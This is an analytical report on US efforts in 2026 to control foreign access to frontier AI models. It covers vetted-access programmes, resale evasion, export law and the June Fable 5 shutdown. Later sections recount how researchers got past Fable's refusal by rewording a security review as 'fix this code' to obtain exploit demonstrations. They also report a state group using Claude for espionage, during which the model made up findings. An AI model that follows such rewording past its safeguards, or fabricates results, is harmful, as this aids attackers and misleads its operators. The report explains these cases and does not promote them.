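Removing the outer filters barely changed how often the model complied with these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. The company had to train a separate version that refused less often. But the test measured how often a model complied, and a determined attacker would keep rephrasing a request until one version worked.

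Safeguards can have little effect on work outside sensitive fields. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. People in sensitive fields are affected more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were refusing many requests from legitimate cyber defenders. Anthropic has also had to revise Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the changes substantially reduced false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

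Dangerous uses are hard to block partly because the same request can be legal or criminal. Breaking into a hospital's network is a routine security test if the hospital has agreed to it, and a developer can't tell from the prompt whether the hospital has agreed.

Safeguards are more useful against terrorists than against a rival state. A terrorist with a false account still faces the restrictions on biology, but a Chinese drone manufacturer with one can use most of the model's abilities, because Anthropic doesn't block ordinary engineering and programming.

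### Project Glasswing

Vetted-access programmes combine the two kinds of control. The developer checks a few customers thoroughly and loosens the safeguards for them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public.

The other launch partners were six large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services), three makers of networking or security products (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. All the named partners have their headquarters in the United States, but people almost everywhere use the software they maintain, so fixing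 a flaw in Windows or Linux also protects users in other countries.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations from more than fifteen countries, on condition that each met its security requirements. Anthropic did not name them, but they worked in fields such as healthcare, power, water and communications. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

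Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists the countries, citing a *Financial Times* source. They include Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe. The list is close to the coalition of democracies that several proposals described. But India would not have been in the small club that Winter-Levy's supporters of control described, and Switzerland is neutral. Anthropic chose the countries in consultation with the US government and others, and it seems to have cared more about protecting important systems than about alliances.

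In August Anthropic gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5, the successor model, by putting it into its own security product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It said partners' security tools would soon include the model. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and an expansion of its verification programme.

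By November that programme had become the usual way for security teams to get Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers three levels of access. One, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking vulnerabilities. It is open to organisations and individuals, and individuals must show identity documents and describe their work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Another level, Red Team Access, allows authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must supply evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent record of finding flaws.

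Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and allows at most 25 users per organisation. A government could start with a procedure like this to choose which foreign companies could use the most dangerous capabilities, since it already involves examining organisations one at a time.

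Anthropic's published requirements concern identity, profession and security, and include no nationality test. At the two higher levels, an organisation must declare that it runs background checks on staff and controls the devices they use, but Anthropic relies largely on the organisation's word. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a violation.

The programme also restricts resale more than an ordinary API does. Approved customers may use the models only for their own security unless Anthropic approves another service. A security company can get permission to run the model for clients if its staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model. These rules address the earlier example of the Japanese reseller by forbidding the most useful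 kind of resale.

### Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two levels since August 2026. Daybreak Blue makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. Partners that joined in August included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI has also offered access to American power-grid operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, and has said it intends to extend the offer to partner countries.

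OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. In OpenAI's tests, it turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's abilities "Critical" under its own risk framework, one level above its predecessor's. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) explains that OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of Daybreak Red customers because of the harm it could do if misused. OpenAI plans to give all Red customers access later.

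| OpenAI access in late 2026 | Strongest models with reduced refusals | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification; a physical security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra | Organisations only | Separate approval and a single controlled sign-in system |
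| GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber | Approved Red organisations | Approval for this model; by default, API requests only from registered network addresses |

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation that wants to join must first prove to an outside verification company that it is a real business. OpenAI then assesses whether it is suitable, and buying a contract does not guarantee admission. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling access, passing it on to outsiders or building it into their products. However, selected partners can offer narrow products and services run by their own staff under a separate scheme, the Daybreak Defense Network.

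Under the rule on registered addresses, OpenAI accepts connections only from a few addresses that the customer has named in advance, so a stolen key is useless to most thieves. A country block, by contrast, lets in everyone outside the listed places. A bank's security team can register its addresses, but OpenAI could hardly ask hundreds of millions of ordinary users to do the same.

### What has got through

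The most serious known failure involved a publicly available model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its Claude coding agent for espionage. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group targeted roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Claude also made up some of its findings, so the operators had to check them by hand.

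China was already an unsupported country, so the group had got past both the checks on users and the safeguards. Anthropic detected the activity through monitoring in September 2025 and could act because it controlled the machines running the model, but the group had already stolen data by then.

Vetted access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed on the first day. A handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum began using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Arab News (*Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They reportedly did not use it for hacking. They got the model before the US government's civilian cyber defence agency did (Tech Brew, 2026), and still had access two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an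 outside vendor and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

These people never had the weights, so Anthropic could in principle end their access at any time. But the case raises doubts about the strategy, because about 50 organisations should be far easier to supervise than millions of customers. Each organisation has its own employees and contractors, and Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June.

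Resale in China is much larger. Companies known there as "transfer stations" openly sell access to Claude, sometimes for a tenth of the official price, so some people in China pay less than permitted customers do. Qian says the companies' customers include students, professors, programmers and businesses. Qian was also able to use Claude in mainland China without triggering the identity check.

To measure part of this market, Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. By looking for the same services in other projects, they identified 17 services that researchers had used in 187 papers, most of them by authors in places, such as China, where developers restrict access.

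Buyers often did not get the model they had paid for. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the services and compared their answers with those of the official versions. Eleven failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the versions from the shadow APIs answered about 37% correctly.

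Some of what is sold in China as "American frontier AI" is therefore something weaker, so counting the sellers overstates how much access has leaked. We can't use the failure rate to estimate the size of that overstatement, because six of the 24 models were versions of China's own DeepSeek, and the other fourteen services may be better or worse. Ten of the 24 models passed the test without a large deviation.

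Developers reply that they can detect and stop this use because it happens on their own systems. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* that the company uses several evolving detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to break up reseller networks. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found had closed by the time they wrote, which gives the developers' claim some support, though nobody has shown that enforcement by developers was the reason. Qian counters that a replacement can appear within hours of a ban because separate groups supply accounts, run the service and find customers, so losing one operator leaves the rest of the trade intact.

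Both can be right, since a ban can interrupt a particular reseller without ending resale. How much these interruptions matter depends largely on what the buyers use the model for. A programmer can tolerate an account that stops working every few weeks, but China's defence ministry would find that harder. The ministry would also have to send its secrets through an anonymous reseller, who might keep and sell the records. It could run its own network of false accounts instead, but its prompts would still pass through the American developer's computers, and the developer could read them.

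## What American law lets the government restrict

Developers block countries, check who owns a customer and vet security teams under their own terms of service, which they can change at any time. A national policy on who may use American models needs legal force. Congress has never set up a licensing system for foreign use of AI models, so the government has relied on export control law, which was developed for goods, designs and files sent abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a foreign user's conversation with a model that stays on a server in Virginia.

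### Items, exports and foreign persons

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Separate State Department rules cover weapons and related technical data.

An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Drawings for a radar component count as technology. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each an export control classification number (ECCN). The number and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. An unlisted item can also require a licence, for example if the exporter knows it is going to a Chinese military-intelligence agency.

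Exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States, including by email. A deemed export happens inside the country. If a Texas chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, based on the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The engineer counts as a foreign person, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that companies incorporated abroad do too. The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology and of source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

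BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement applies at once, so the company has to stop those exports until it gets a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public restrictions have often followed.

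The letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but it calls the order unprecedented because it covered every foreign person in the world. A letter that named only Chinese and Russian users would have fitted the second ground much better. It would also have been closer to what the strategy requires, which is to bar adversaries while still allowing access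 to allies such as Japan.

### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: the model's weights, the dangerous answers the model can give, and any use of the model at all.

Weights fit the law most easily, because a company can send them abroad as a file. Mayer Brown still sees a gap, since technology has to be necessary for some other controlled item and Commerce's letter did not identify one. A bigger problem is that a control on weights would not cover API customers and would mostly affect a developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that it might shut out some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaws the government was worried about. The control would also apply when a developer wanted to host a model in Frankfurt or Mumbai, since the weights would have to go there. The government could therefore use it to decide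 which countries may host a closed model, but not which countries may use one.

A model's answers can also count as controlled technology. If a model writes accurate instructions for making a controlled radar component, the law treats them the same as instructions written by a person. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case and describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled under the State Department's rules. Nobody built the equipment to check the answers, so the test is better evidence of legal exposure than of danger. The article concludes that the developer is the exporter, because the developer decides who gets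 access. A jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer, since civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault.

Export law exempts information that is public, and much of what models write comes from public sources. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one user does not publish it.

If the problem is a model's answers, the government has a reason to block certain answers, but it has a reason to ban all foreign use only if the developer's filters can't block them. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could. Harvard Law Review adds that Commerce's letter named the two models but no particular outputs, and that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release.

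Checking each chatbot answer for controlled information would be very hard. Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. In Just Security's example, a transfer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada may need one for a South African in the United States, and the law may prohibit it for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has seconds to answer, and its operator often doesn't know the user's nationality.

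The government can decide which countries may use a model only under the broadest reading, which counts any foreign use as an export. This reading has the least support in past practice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and someone who asks Claude about tax law learns almost nothing about its weights or code.

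Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign company could train a rival model on enough of Claude's answers, a process called distillation, so access gives away part of what makes the model valuable. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering object code. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. A court might consider distillation by a well-funded laboratory a more serious threat than reverse engineering. Even then, the argument supports limiting bulk use better than it supports cutting off a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

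In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that if officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical facts later. The long-standing coverage of intangible technology and software is a good reason to think a model can be an item under export law, but it doesn't settle whether answering a prompt exports that item.

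Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026, arguing that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act and other laws allow (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it made a bad decision. This gives the government some protection even where its legal theory is weak, and a company that depends on good relations with the government may prefer to comply and negotiate.

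### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of this by giving BIS explicit power over remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cover a foreign person who accesses an item under American jurisdiction over the internet or another network (CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill a month earlier (U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025)). Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists Senate passage of the House bill as pending.

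Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence against it, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. The strength of this argument depends on what the bill would do. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would expand BIS's authority, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes it as an attempt to clarify that the law already covers certain remote access. Either way, a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own opinions are better evidence, since the agency told companies for years that this kind of service was not an export.

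If the bill became law, it would remove the main legal objection to a rule that admitted users in Japan and barred users in China. BIS would still have to write that rule and decide which models to control and for which countries.

### Sanctions and free speech

The government might also be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to bar Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. Sanctions law covers transactions with foreigners, so the Treasury would not have to prove that a prompt causes an export. But to protect the exchange of ideas, Congress barred the government from using the statute to control "informational materials", and a model's answers might well qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review considers this route even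 weaker legally than the one Commerce took.

The constitutional dispute goes back to the 1990s, when the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

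The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that represented Bernstein, sees the controls on Anthropic's models as the same mistake. EFF argues that people need access to such tools to exercise free expression, and that export controls are especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that there is a clear case for treating language models themselves as pure speech. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

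Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison between weights and source code. People write and read source code, but even a skilled engineer can't read billions of weights, which mainly serve to make a machine do something. On this view, the government could in most cases restrict the export of weights without raising a free-speech problem. But Rozenshtein also thinks a restriction on using a model could violate users' rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. A control on API access is therefore more open to this objection than a control on weights.

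The strength of a First Amendment challenge depends on whose access the government cuts off. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Shanghai would have little to argue in an American court. An American customer who loses access to a model because the developer can't separate foreigners from citizens has a much stronger complaint. The developer could also claim its own right to send information to foreigners. Even so, a narrow control on adversaries would probably be easier to defend than a broad one that accidentally reached Americans.

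### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closer than anyone to writing a general rule for this strategy. In its last days, in January 2025, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. For advanced chips, the rule sorted countries into three tiers.

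| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Limited quantities, with more for approved data-centre companies |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and Macau | Effectively none |

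Poland, a NATO member, was in the second tier with the United Arab Emirates. Separating allies from other countries was as awkward here as in the proposals for a coalition of democracies.

The rule also created ECCN 4E091, the control list's first entry for model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in first-tier countries could generally receive these weights without a licence. The rule did not cover published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes BIS for trying to control weights and then exempting most of them. The exemption made sense because a licence requirement can't recover a file that anyone can download. The rule did not restrict foreign customers' use of closed models through an API.

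Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Industry and several allied governments had also protested. BIS did not remove the text at the time, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts still applied. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026. So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, it already had a control on weights that it had promised not to use.

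### Why a compute threshold misses strong models

Regulators often define powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer knows this figure before anyone has tested the model, and can't change it by training the model to do badly on a test. A common estimate is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold in the Diffusion Rule.

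Any fixed threshold covers less and less of what the government cares about as training methods improve, because developers need less computation to reach the same ability. A regulator can lower the threshold, but it will then also cover older, weaker models. For example, the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

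Developers use computing power for many experiments as well as the final training run. This is a reason to control a rival's total supply of chips, even if the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

The government could instead test what a model can do, but it would then have to decide which results justify a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two standards. Under the first, a model must add materially to what an adversary could already do with other tools. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough, even if other models have it. Anthropic relied on the first standard in June, when it defended its models by saying that public models could find the same flaws. The second is easier to administer and lets a government act before a capability has spread, but almost every frontier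 model would meet it. Hoefer complains that officials are choosing between these standards case by case, without publishing a rule.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish such a rule by putting models with specified technical features in the control list's temporary category for items it has not yet fully classified. Developers would at least know in advance which abilities would trigger a licence requirement.

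### Two executive orders

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order left "covered frontier model" undefined and told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability by 1 August to decide which models qualified.

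Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require formal licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Officials can use early access to a model to decide whether they want to restrict it, but the order gives them no new power to do so, because a president can't enlarge an agency's legal authority by executive order.

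Developers may still find it hard to refuse the review. Anthropic received the export-control letter ten days after Trump signed the order, even though it had given the government a preview of its model and cooperated on reducing the risks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review is after that. A company that expects such a letter has a strong reason to cooperate, although Anthropic's experience suggests cooperation doesn't guarantee much.

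Executive Order 14320, from July 2025, set up a programme to promote, rather than restrict, exports of complete American AI packages, which must include chips, data-centre services, models and applications. The government can offer loans, guarantees and other financing for the packages it selects. The stated aims are to strengthen relationships with allies and to make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology (White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025)).

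The two policies are formally compatible because every package must comply with export controls, but the same department promotes American models abroad and can require a licence for them without notice. Executive Order 14320, like most such orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. If a ministry in Jakarta built its tax system on an American package, the order would not guarantee that the model stayed available.

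### Rented chips

A Chinese developer can also rent advanced processors in another country and train its own model on them over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this "a path of least resistance" around controls on physical chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately and the public can comment afterwards.

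The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application case by case. The requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips to serve others and later starts serving Chinese customers. Centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

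"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with how many bits each operation handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting work between them.

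BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The list includes Thailand, a US treaty ally, so BIS again considered the risk of diversion as well as alliances.

In its rule on remote access, BIS attached conditions to the chip's shipment abroad and to later changes in its use, so it did not have to argue that using a chip over the internet is an export. If a Chinese company rents chips inside the United States, or a Chinese user sends prompts to an American data centre, there is no shipment abroad to which BIS can attach a condition.

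| What a Chinese company does | What leaves the United States | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 1,000 H100s in another country | The chips | The data centre's supply needs a licence |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | The results of its computing | Outside the November rule; the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over it |
| Receives a closed model's weights | The weights | No entry on the control list specifically for weights, though BIS could require a licence by letter |
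| Uses a closed model hosted in Virginia | The model's answers | BIS claimed power over this in June; lawyers dispute it |

A customer who rents chips can use them to train a rival model or run stolen weights without safeguards, and the data centre's operator may see only how much computing the customer uses. When a customer rents a model instead, the developer can filter, record and stop the model's answers. Chip rental is therefore the greater danger if the aim is to slow down Chinese developers.

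A limit on quantity also works better for chips than for access to models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of processors for weeks or months, so BIS can ignore small renters and still catch the projects it worries about. But a model can produce a dangerous answer with a tiny fraction of the computing power that the November rule sets as its threshold.

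## The June 2026 order to cut off foreign users

The Commerce Department first used its disputed power over hosted models on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening, and the department withdrew the controls 18 days later. The episode is the best evidence so far of how the power works in practice, whatever a court might decide about the legal theory.

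### From launch to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were bad before the company released either model. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after it tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's vetted-access programme, Project Glasswing, then strained relations further. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. The additions reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency pushed for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

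On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards and Mythos to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

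On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. Bloomberg (2026) obtained a copy, in which Lutnick required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm.

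The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off Americans as well. Its older models remained available. Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5, but it still had to cut off all of them, probably because an American bank may employ an Indian engineer and the order made no exception for employees.

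| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public in countries Anthropic serves | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public again | The approved US organisations, with others to follow |

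### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, gave the government's side on X the next day. In his account, as reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, its chief executive Dario Amodei answered that it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026). They had some reason to be alarmed, because Anthropic had said for two months that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for the public, and now there was apparently a way past the safeguards that made Fable different.

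Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. It says that in the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which also reports the officials' complaints, Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. The two accounts of Friday's calls could both be partly true if Amodei refused to withdraw the model but was willing to work on its safeguards. No recording or transcript that would settle the question has come out.

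Anthropic showed Amazon's report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which Moussouris wrote, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it all for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

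Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's software. Amazon had a slightly more specific worry. People familiar with it told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Both defenders and attackers routinely write these programs.

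Anthropic's first statement did not mention that Fable had, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its longer account on 30 June did, so the first statement had made the finding sound a little less serious than it was. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, this jailbreak gave Chinese military intelligence nothing it couldn't get from a Chinese model.

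Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making much the same point about what other models could do. The letter is fairly good evidence about the tools they use every day, but poor evidence about the jailbreak, because most of them hadn't read Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

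Officials may have been worried about more than one technique. If Amazon could find a gap within days, somebody else might find a bigger one, and Anthropic expected that people would eventually discover a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities. This was a sensible reason for caution, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the release went ahead, and to other companies' models, which the order did not cover.

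Albergotti's source gave another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion would at least explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had deliberately given them access to the model's hacking abilities.

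Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. The government has published neither that evaluation nor any evidence about Chinese access, and Amazon's report remains private. Officials may have known of something worse. The public evidence strongly favors Anthropic on the technical dispute, but the only evidence on whether it refused to act is the two sides' conflicting accounts.

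### How the controls came off

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. They resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 again, but only to organisations on a list attached to a second letter. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

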